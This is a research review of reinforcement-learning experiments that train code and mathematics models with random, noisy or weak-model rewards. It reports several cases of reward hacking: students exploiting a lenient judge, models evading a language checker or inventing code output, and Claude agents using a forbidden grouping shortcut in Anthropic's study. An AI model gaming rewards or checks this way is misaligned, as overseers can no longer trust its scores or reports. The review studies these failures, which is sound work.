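Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and changed only the reward. In one version, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test from MATH.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
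|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

Training with correct answers raised the model's score by only two points more than training with its own majority votes, and by about eight points more than training with random rewards.

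PGR can be misleadingly high when the student has learned nothing from its supervisor. The model scored 78.5% with full supervision and 70.8% with labels assigned by coin toss. If a supervisor that scores 60% had assigned those coin-toss labels, PGR would be (70.8 − 60) / (78.5 − 60) = 0.58.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. The model often worked through mathematics problems by writing Python, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with Python from 65% to about 90% or more.

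This habit can explain only part of the improvement. With 65% of answers in Python, the two accuracies average to the starting score of 49.4%. If the model had written Python every time with the same accuracy, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. That is just over half of the gain from coin tosses, so the model's answers must also have improved in some other way.

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from rewards for wrong answers, though smaller models were less likely to gain from random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards, and OLMo 2 improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed rewards for correct answers to improve substantially on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than its training data. The other rewards changed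 its scores on those problems by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These evaluations all used mathematics problems, so they don't show whether random rewards make models better at writing programs.

Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that Shao and colleagues sometimes raised its initial score with a prompt unrelated to the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in this and similar papers with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

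### Why uninformative rewards might help

A coin toss is equally likely to reward any answer, so each answer's average advantage is zero and the updates should cancel out over time. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to how GRPO clips its updates. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by a set proportion.

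Suppose both limits are 20%. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but downward pushes stop at 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to favour that token. A token with probability 0.1 can reach both limits, at 0.12 and 0.08. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this and hypothesizes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. Models may also have seen the problems in HumanEval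 and MBPP, which have been public since 2021.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause of the gains from random rewards, because clipping has too small an effect, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to stronger models writing fewer wrong answers, which leaves fewer for random rewards to reinforce by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, considers the question open because these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

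### Random rewards for program writing

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested random rewards on programs by training checkpoints from different points in the development of OLMo 2 7B, with MBPP as one of the tasks. On MBPP, true test results and random rewards both first produced gains at checkpoints from the late stage of training, when developers add carefully chosen, task-focused data. But in arithmetic, correct rewards began to work much earlier than random ones. So at least some of this model's gain on short Python tasks did not depend on knowing which programs were correct.

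It is harder to say how much, because the curves for code show the best of several runs at each checkpoint, and choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers. The paper proves that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, but the proof doesn't cover choosing a run afterwards by its scores.

On arithmetic, the average effect of random rewards across twelve late-stage checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded ten points at only three checkpoints. Someone who trained one model with random rewards and had no way to measure the result could easily make the model worse.

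One of the arithmetic experiments resembles weak supervision. A checkpoint that scored 2.5% wrote a fixed set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then separately trained that checkpoint and a later one, which scored 13.5%, on the same answers and rewards. In 16 runs each, the weaker checkpoint never finished above 9.5%, while the stronger one reached 80.0% in its best run.

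This supports the fourth view, since the same poor material helped one learner far more than the other. But the stronger learner gained only 4.5 points on average across its sixteen runs, and less than half a point without the best run.

The paper also allows that the change could be shallow, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next token. For code, the model might stop adding stray text that keeps a program from running, which would raise its score without making it better at programming.

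### Training on the model's own programs

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, trained code models with no tests, reference programs or supervisor. They wanted models to cope with badly written requests, so they took prompts from HumanEval, MBPP and a set of LeetCode problems and added typos, changed words or paraphrased whole passages. Their method, NTRL-Code, works as follows:

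1. The model tries to correct the damaged prompt.
2. It writes 64 programs from the corrected prompt.
3. A computer groups the programs that have the same structure once it ignores variable names, comments and layout. A program from the largest group becomes the target.
4. The model writes 32 more programs, this time from the damaged prompt. Half of each program's reward depends on how closely its text resembles the target, a quarter on whether it contains a code block, and a quarter on avoiding repetition.
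5. GRPO updates the model on these rewards.

After 100 updates, three models with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters had improved by an average of 3.0 to 4.0 points on the damaged prompts. The researchers also removed parts of the method for the smallest model. These are its HumanEval scores, averaged over the three kinds of damage:

| Training | Programs that pass (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5 |
| Rewards for a code block and no repetition | 55.5 |
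| Reward for resembling the target | 55.1 |
| All three rewards, without correcting the prompt | 55.3 |
| All three rewards, with the corrected prompt | 58.9 |

Rewards that ignore what the program does gained only one point. The full method gained about four and a half points, or roughly seven of the 164 problems, so the model's own most common program was a useful guide. This is a clear case of elicitation in program writing, because all the information came from the model itself.

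However, most of the gain disappeared when the model chose its target from the damaged prompt. The model seems to have learned mainly to treat a damaged prompt as it already treated a clean one, which is much narrower than learning to solve harder problems. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that shared bugs can also make the target wrong. They did not train a model with random rewards, so their comparison of different rewards is only a partial control.

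### Anthropic's test with a weak judge

Anthropic has tested elicitation on a different coding task, judging programs rather than writing them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Each model reads a TACO problem and a proposed solution, and predicts whether the solution is correct. The researchers trained on easy to medium problems and also tested the student on medium-hard to very hard ones.

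Several language models wrote the solutions. Half of the solutions at each difficulty level were correct, so a model couldn't do well just by rejecting solutions to hard problems. In general, running the code on good tests could show whether such solutions are correct without using either model.

The researchers tuned four training methods from earlier work:

- training the student on all the supervisor's labels
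- training it only on labels of which the supervisor was confident
- training it without the supervisor, starting from its own untrained predictions
- training it with reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

They also tried a carefully written prompt with no training. The prompt and the training without a supervisor are the kinds of control needed to test the fourth view. Most of the five baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2 across the project's tasks, which also included checking mathematics and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

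Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods, working only on the chatbot task. The researchers applied two of the resulting methods to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human-tuned baseline's result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

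Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the untrained student's judgements, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the method follows the student whenever they disagree. If the untrained student is right 80% of the time, the training labels improve from 60% to 80% accuracy. If it is right only 55% of the time, they fall to 55%, and the student would do better training on the supervisor's labels.

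They hit a similar limit when they tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which chat replies are more helpful. The method gained half a point, which could be noise. They say the model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect a better way of eliciting them would have helped. Elicitation can only work with what the student already has, and a method developed on one task can overestimate what the student has on another.

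A high PGR can also come from shortcuts rather than elicitation or teaching. In the coding task, some of the Claude agents learned to group solutions by the model that had written them, and found that some groups contained more correct solutions than others. Anthropic disqualified the entries that used such shortcuts.

### Errors that differ from the supervisor's

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why students improve. It argues that a supervisor can also pass on knowledge that the student lacks. Two models with the same accuracy may fail on different questions, so a student can learn from its supervisor even if the student is the better model overall.

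To test this, they needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The paper's version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer instead of their final choices.

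Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap, which explains about 12% of the remaining variation.

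They then compared each weakly supervised student with a copy trained on correct labels, which they took as a measure of what elicitation alone could achieve. On questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. They attributed this to elicitation, because the supervisor's own answers were wrong. On questions that the copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attributed to knowledge from the supervisor.

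That second figure probably overstates what the student learned from its supervisor. Two training runs of one model can give different answers to borderline questions even with the same labels, so a weakly supervised student would get some of these questions right by chance. Training a second copy on correct labels would show how often this happens. The supervisors also started out ahead, averaging 79.2% against 75.1% for the untrained students, so it isn't surprising that they correctly answered some questions the students got wrong.

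None of the 15 tasks involved writing programs, and the results are correlations. Still, the explanation suggests that a weak code model could help by solving problems that the student fails, or by choosing test inputs that expose the student's bugs. Opportunities for both may become rarer as models improve. In a separate comparison of 130 models on multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

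### Which controls the code experiments included

None of the main experiments with weak programs or weak-written tests included a run with random rewards. They did include other comparisons:

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: 9B programs for a 27B student | The student's own programs, with the same filter | About equal at the smaller budget |
| Park and colleagues: OPRD with an 8B teacher | Trusted tests alone | OPRD higher on average over training |
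| Wang and colleagues: 4B model's tests for a 14B student | Trusted tests | Similar gains |
| Li and colleagues: ATGEN's tests for a 3B student | Tests from two less accurate test writers | ATGEN's student clearly better |

We would expect the tie in Bansal and colleagues' experiment if the weak programs contained little that was new to the student. But trusted tests filtered both sets of programs, so the student may still have learned from the tests. OPRD's lead over tests alone suggests that the teacher helped, at least by speeding up learning.

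The gains in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have been similar because the 4B model's tests were nearly as informative as the trusted ones, or because the student needed little information to improve. Training the student with random rewards would help to distinguish these explanations, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control. The control is especially relevant here because the student belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. However, the student was instruction-tuned, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found only marginal gains when it trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so random rewards might have done little for this student too.

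Li and colleagues' result is the best evidence here against a strong form of the fourth view. If practice alone produced the gain, all three copies of their student should have finished at about the same level. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the best copy's gain came from ATGEN's tests, because inaccurate tests may have held the other two back.

The experiments in the table report overall scores, which also hide the problems on which teaching would be easiest to recognize. These are problems that the student fails in hundreds of attempts before training, so its own most common program is no help. If the student solves similar new problems after training on a weaker model's programs or tests, and a copy trained with random rewards still fails them, the supervisor has probably taught it something.

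## Do wrong test verdicts average out in training?

Tests written by weaker models give some wrong verdicts, and the second and third views differ on how training on thousands of them affects the student. Correct verdicts should outweigh random errors, so the student should still improve. But if the tests accept the same wrong program every time, more training only rewards that program more often.

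### Why random errors cancel

Suppose that every wrong program passes with the same probability a, every correct program fails with the same probability b, and each verdict is a fresh draw. Let R be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward the program receives. A correct program earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so

$$E[r \mid R] = a + (1-a-b)\,R$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a correct program earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Reinforcement learning moves the student's parameters θ in the direction that raises the average reward. The constant a doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out:

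$$\nabla_\theta E[r] = (1-a-b)\,\nabla_\theta E[R]$$

The average update therefore points the same way as it would with perfect tests, but is 70% as large. A single update can still point the wrong way, and the errors cancel only over many updates. The average update is zero if a + b = 1, and training makes the student worse if a + b is greater than 1.

GRPO's normalization doesn't change the direction of the average update, but it does change how much wrong verdicts shrink it. In a large group where a quarter of the programs are correct, perfect tests give correct programs an average advantage 2.31 higher than wrong ones. If the tests pass 10% of wrong programs and fail 20% of correct ones (a = 0.1, b = 0.2), the gap falls to 1.57, or 68% of its value with perfect tests. If only 5% of the programs are correct, the same error rates reduce the gap from 4.59 to 2.05, or 45%. The reduction is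 larger on hard problems because GRPO normally amplifies rare successes by dividing by a small standard deviation, and false positives make that standard deviation larger.

Small groups also produce some useless updates. If all eight programs in a group are wrong, perfect tests give no training signal. But if each wrong program passes with probability a = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight passes, and GRPO then makes that program more likely. Because the errors are random, they favor different wrong programs each time, so these updates cancel on average but add noise.

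### The point at which learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into a theory of how a student changes over a whole training run. They write J for 1 − a − b. In the simplest version, the student writes a wrong program with probability w, and w changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, w shrinks toward zero and the student ends up as good as one trained on perfect tests. If J is negative, w grows toward one. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", and they estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5.

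The slowdown can be worse late in training. If the tests never reject a correct program, the theory predicts that w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then takes about three times as many updates. With a fixed rate of false negatives, w falls only as 1/t, and the same cut takes ten times as many. Nearly all programs are correct by then, so without false negatives, failures are rare and GRPO gives each one a large negative advantage. False negatives make failures more common, which reduces the negative advantage given to the few wrong programs.

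Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with random errors added to the test verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The prediction of full recovery holds only without GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, according to *Checking the Checkers*, training settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up the loss.

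### How much random noise a code model tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the performance lost at different levels of noise, also on code with random errors. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a set probability that they would reverse every verdict on all 16 of the student's programs. The scores below are essentially the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, late in training. The model scored 48.7 before training.

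| Chance of reversal | Score | Difference from no noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

With up to 20% noise, the measured loss is under one point, although the intervals include losses of three or four points. At 40% noise, J is still 0.2, so the theory predicts a full recovery with enough training, but 260 rounds were not enough.

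Reversing the verdicts for a whole group is a mild kind of error. It turns every advantage A into −A, so with 20% noise the average is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A. Each problem came up about 33 times during training, and whether its verdicts were reversed was decided at random each time, so the chance that a given problem had reversed verdicts most of the time was below one in 10,000. If the researchers had instead permanently reversed the verdicts on 20% of the problems, training would have rewarded the wrong programs on about 75 problems every time they came up.

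Errors lowered the final score more when they occurred separately than when they flipped a whole group of programs together. At 10% noise, the score was 88.3 when whole groups flipped together, 86.3 when each program's verdicts flipped separately, and 85.2 when each test result flipped separately. The last two figures each come from only two runs. Separate errors can change which programs in a group look best, and the researchers tested them only at 10% noise, so the tolerance of 20% noise may not extend to them.

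The run with 50% noise is also relevant to the fourth view. Its verdicts carried no information on average, yet the best score during training averaged 59.9, eleven points above the untrained model. The researchers had left intact the reward's small penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the gain in all of these runs may come from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

### Correcting for known error rates

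If we know a and b, we can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this by solving the first equation for R:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

They call this the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only b and replaces a pass with b and a fail with b − 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the values are:

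| | Pass | Fail | Average for a correct program | Average for a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction, because its normalization removes any constant subtracted from the rewards or used to divide them. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update instead of the normalized advantages.

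They tested the corrections on mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random errors at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with perfect verdicts. Another experiment used real errors from a rule-based checker, which sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. A small language model rechecked a sample of the rejections to estimate b. Adding the forward correction raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone.

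Each correction subtracts a constant from every verdict, and the backward version also multiplies by a constant, so neither identifies which verdicts are wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* as effectively a change in learning rate. The corrected runs also skipped the usual normalization, so part of the gain may come from skipping it.

Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20%. J was therefore at least 0.35 for every format. Even so, uncorrected training lowered a 1.5B model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. So noise with a positive J did more than slow this model's learning, and changing the size and centring of the updates was enough to prevent the drop.

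These errors were partly persistent, because the same text always received the same verdict on the same problem. But changing one word in a solution led to a new random draw for its verdict, so the student could hardly learn to exploit a particular mistake. A test suite's verdict, by contrast, depends on what a program does, so renaming the program's variables doesn't change it.

### When the same wrong program always passes

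The derivation assumed that every wrong program has the same chance of passing. A fixed test suite normally gives each program a fixed verdict, so that chance is 1 for some wrong programs and 0 for the rest. The average reward is then

$$E[r] = P(\text{correct and accepted}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted})$$

With random errors, the second term is a fixed fraction of all the wrong programs, so the student can't raise its reward by favoring some wrong programs over others. With persistent errors, the same wrong programs pass each time, and the student can raise its reward by writing more of them.

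Suppose the tests for the second-largest-number task never include a repeated maximum. The student writes a correct program 10% of the time, the wrong program `sorted(xs)[-2]` 18% of the time, and other wrong programs 72% of the time. The tests accept the correct programs and `sorted(xs)[-2]` and reject the rest, so a = 18/90 = 0.2, b = 0 and J = 0.8. The table shows the average advantage of each kind of program in a large group, both with these tests and with random errors at the same rates.

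| Program | Share | Random errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | +1.60 | +1.60 |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 18% | −0.18 | +1.60 |
| Other wrong programs | 72% | −0.18 | −0.62 |

In both cases 28% of the programs pass, so a developer couldn't tell them apart at this point from the pass rate alone. But training makes the bug less common when the errors are random, and reinforces it exactly as much as the correct program when they are persistent.

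Rad and colleagues' equations also cover problems with several correct solutions. Among solutions with equal rewards, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others, which does not reduce accuracy when all of them are correct. Here the bug earns the same reward as the correct program and starts out more common, so the same equations predict that the student, which solved the problem in one attempt out of ten before training, will end up writing only the bug and never solve it. J falls from 0.8 toward 0 because the bug comes to make up nearly all of the remaining wrong programs.

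This prediction treats the problem in isolation. A real student also trains on other problems and may learn from some of them to check for duplicates. Correcting the rewards wouldn't help, though, because the correction assigns the same value to every program that passes.

Persistent false negatives do less harm if the student can avoid them. A checker that rejects one output format will push the student toward another. But the wrong test [5, 5, 3] → 5 rejects every correct program and accepts programs with the bug. Here b would be 1 and J would be −0.2, so training on that problem would teach the wrong answer from the start.

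### Plateaus and collapses in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues compared random and persistent errors in a controlled setting. The task was arithmetic, not code, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With perfect verdicts, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built specific faults into the checker:

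| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower start, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
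| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The checker that rejected English answers began with a false-negative rate close to 100%, but Qwen learned to get past it by answering in Chinese. OLMo learned to get past it by adding repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program.

The two keywords had different effects because they led the model to answer in different ways. When the model was rewarded for "Certainly", it started its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic much as before. Soon almost every answer passed, which left little training signal, so the model stopped improving. The reward for "python" led it to write Python code that it couldn't run and make up the output. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054.

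Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that all answers containing a phrase would have earned from a perfect checker. They trained a separate model for each of many three-word phrases. When a phrase was common at the start and its average advantage was negative, rewarding it caused a collapse. When the average was positive, accuracy usually levelled off below the level reached with perfect verdicts. Rare phrases with a negative average mostly disappeared because the reward for correct answers discouraged them.

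The initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low.

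The solution `sorted(xs)[-2]` resembles a nearly correct answer, because much of the reasoning behind it is sound. Rewarding it might stop a student from improving without ruining what the student can already do. A program that only returns the answers to a few known inputs is more like the "python" case. I am extrapolating from arithmetic here, and Egashira and colleagues name code generation as a next step.

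They also used the perfect checker for some of the updates. Using it for one update in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required it for every second update. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A model can easily say "Certainly" and still get the arithmetic right, but a program with the repeated-maximum bug can't be correct. Trusted tests on the same problem would have to make the student give up the bug, so they may be needed more often.

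### Persistent errors in code

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of persistent errors in code training, using real faults in contest problems. The student models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The researchers filtered their training set down to 8,520 problems with strong tests, then added flawed problems in two separate experiments.

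To study false negatives, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed some of the tests. The student stopped improving at a lower level. They suspect that it abandoned correct algorithms on the flawed problems and then couldn't use them on test problems that needed the same ideas.

To study false positives, they added problems with weak tests. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect the student had learned to ignore unusual cases, or to write brute-force programs that are too slow for large inputs. One source of weak tests was DeepCoder, the collection that Park and colleagues used for OPRD. Chen, Yang and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's selected tests but failed the official ones.

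The plateau from false negatives seems to contradict Egashira and colleagues, who found only a delay. The results probably differ because the student could avoid the error in their arithmetic experiments, where a correct answer in another format or language still passed. When a test expects the wrong output, no correct program passes, so the student gets no useful signal on that problem. Egashira and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which a checker rejects every answer from one domain.

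These two experiments give the most direct evidence here that real test errors can harm a code model, but they don't isolate the effect of those errors. The added problems may also have differed in subject and difficulty, and the paper reports neither the error rates nor repeated runs. It shows the results as training curves and doesn't test its explanations. Training on the same added problems with repaired tests would have shown how much of the harm came from the wrong verdicts.

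Plesner and colleagues also ran an experiment with a smaller model's real mistakes. Instead of executing the tests, they asked a language model judge to predict whether each program would pass each one. The judge sampled without randomness, so it should normally give the same program the same verdict. With a 30B judge, the 8B student's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 when the tests were executed. With a 4B judge, the student's score peaked at only 70.4 early in training, then fell to 65.2 while the rewards from the judge kept rising.

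That decline looks like a student learning to satisfy its judge at the expense of writing correct programs. Both judges accepted more than 90% of true passes, but the 4B judge also accepted more failures. However, there was only one run per judge, and the 4B judge made more errors as well as different ones, so we can't tell whether random errors at the same rates would have done as much damage. The experiment also only covered a weak model's predictions about trusted tests, and a model that writes tests may make other mistakes.

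### The comparison that would settle it

None of these experiments compares random errors with a weak author's real ones on the same programming problems at the same rates. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, comes close by training on the same MBPP tasks with two different test suites, but neither came from a weak model and there was no run with matched random errors. A decisive experiment would train one student on one set of problems in four ways:

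| Run | Verdict on each program |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The result of the trusted tests |
| Weak-written | The result of the weaker model's tests |
| Random errors | The trusted result, reversed at random at the weak tests' rates, with a new draw every time |
| Fixed random errors | The same, but with one draw for each distinct program, which then keeps its verdict |

If the weak-written run finished level with the random one, the second view would be right that the weak tests' errors average out. If it finished lower and the run with fixed random errors dropped by a similar amount, the errors' persistence alone would explain the drop. If only the weak-written run fell behind, the harm would come from the particular mistakes that the weak model makes, as the third view holds.

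For the last run, two programs should count as the same if they give the same outputs on a large set of inputs. Otherwise the student could get a new draw by renaming a variable, as it could by rewording an answer in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers would have to measure the rates a and b separately for each problem, on the student's own programs, because an average over all problems could hide some on which J is negative. The rates also change as the student learns. Matching only the starting rates would show whether developers can predict the outcome by checking the tests before training. Updating the rates throughout training would show whether the pattern of errors matters beyond their number.

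The supervisor should be worse at programming than the student, and the problems should include many that the supervisor can't solve, because its tests are most likely to be wrong there. The student should also be a model that gains little from random rewards. Otherwise all four runs might produce equally good models because the verdicts hardly affect training.

The experiment would need many repeated runs, because scores in Plesner and colleagues' experiment typically varied by about 1.3 points between runs with the same settings. Each of the four arms would need about fourteen runs to measure a difference to within one point. At the 64 GPU-hours per run that they report, this would take roughly 3,600 GPU-hours for a model the size of theirs on short Python problems.

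## Which bugs does the student keep?

A student can outscore its supervisor and still fail mostly where the supervisor fails. Suppose a supervisor solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the student it has trained solves 60:

| | Student solves | Student fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor solves | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supervisor fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The student solves 15 tasks that the supervisor fails and fails five that the supervisor solves, a net gain of ten. But 35 of its 40 failures are on tasks that the supervisor also fails. Its score would still be 60 if only half of its failures were shared with the supervisor.

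Theorists of weak-to-strong generalization have tied the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality in which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement, plus a correction term. In the table, the student and supervisor differ on 20 tasks, and the student is right on 15 of them. We can't tell from the inequality which mistakes they still share.

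### Failing the same task and making the same mistake

Two models will share some failures by chance. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, calculate how many to expect. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are unrelated, they should have about F₁F₂/T failed tests in common. The same formula works for tasks. For the models in the table, it gives 50 × 40 / 100 = 20 shared failures. They actually share 35, which is about six standard deviations higher.

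Even an excess this large doesn't show that the student learned its failures from the supervisor, because some tasks are hard for every model. Nogueira and colleagues compared programs by twelve existing models on 224 contest problems. Although they didn't train any of the models, programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A fair baseline is therefore the student's own overlap with the supervisor before training. If the student already failed those 35 tasks, training didn't cause the failures, though it didn't fix them.

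Two programs can also fail the same task for different reasons. Take two wrong programs for the second-largest-number task:

| Program | Output on [5, 5, 3] | Output on [1, 8, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 4 |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 5 | 4 |
| `max(xs)` | 5 | 8 |

Both wrong programs return 5 on the first list, but only `max(xs)` is wrong on the second. Comparing bugs therefore requires many inputs. One bug can also look like several. Nogueira and colleagues inspected programs by hand and found that those failing different sets of tests often had the same underlying fault.

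*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. A supervisor and student from one model family may therefore share many bugs before any training. The measure should work better for code, because two programs that should return a whole number seldom return the same wrong one by accident. On a question with four options, two models that pick a wrong one at random agree a third of the time.

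### Training with three tests or a hundred

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang tracked the bugs through training. The experiment compared MBPP's original tests, about three per task, with the automatically generated ones in MBPP+, about 105 per task. The expected outputs of the extra tests come from running the dataset's reference solutions.

Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang rewarded some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra MBPP+ tests instead. Both versions trained for 400 steps with the same settings and five random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses, thresholds and number of runs before collecting the data.

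Before training, Zhang checked where the original tests were weak. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran them on both the original tests and the extra ones. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

Zhang used the extra tests to score every model on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval problems. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had preregistered. So the weaker tests did little measurable harm to the average score.

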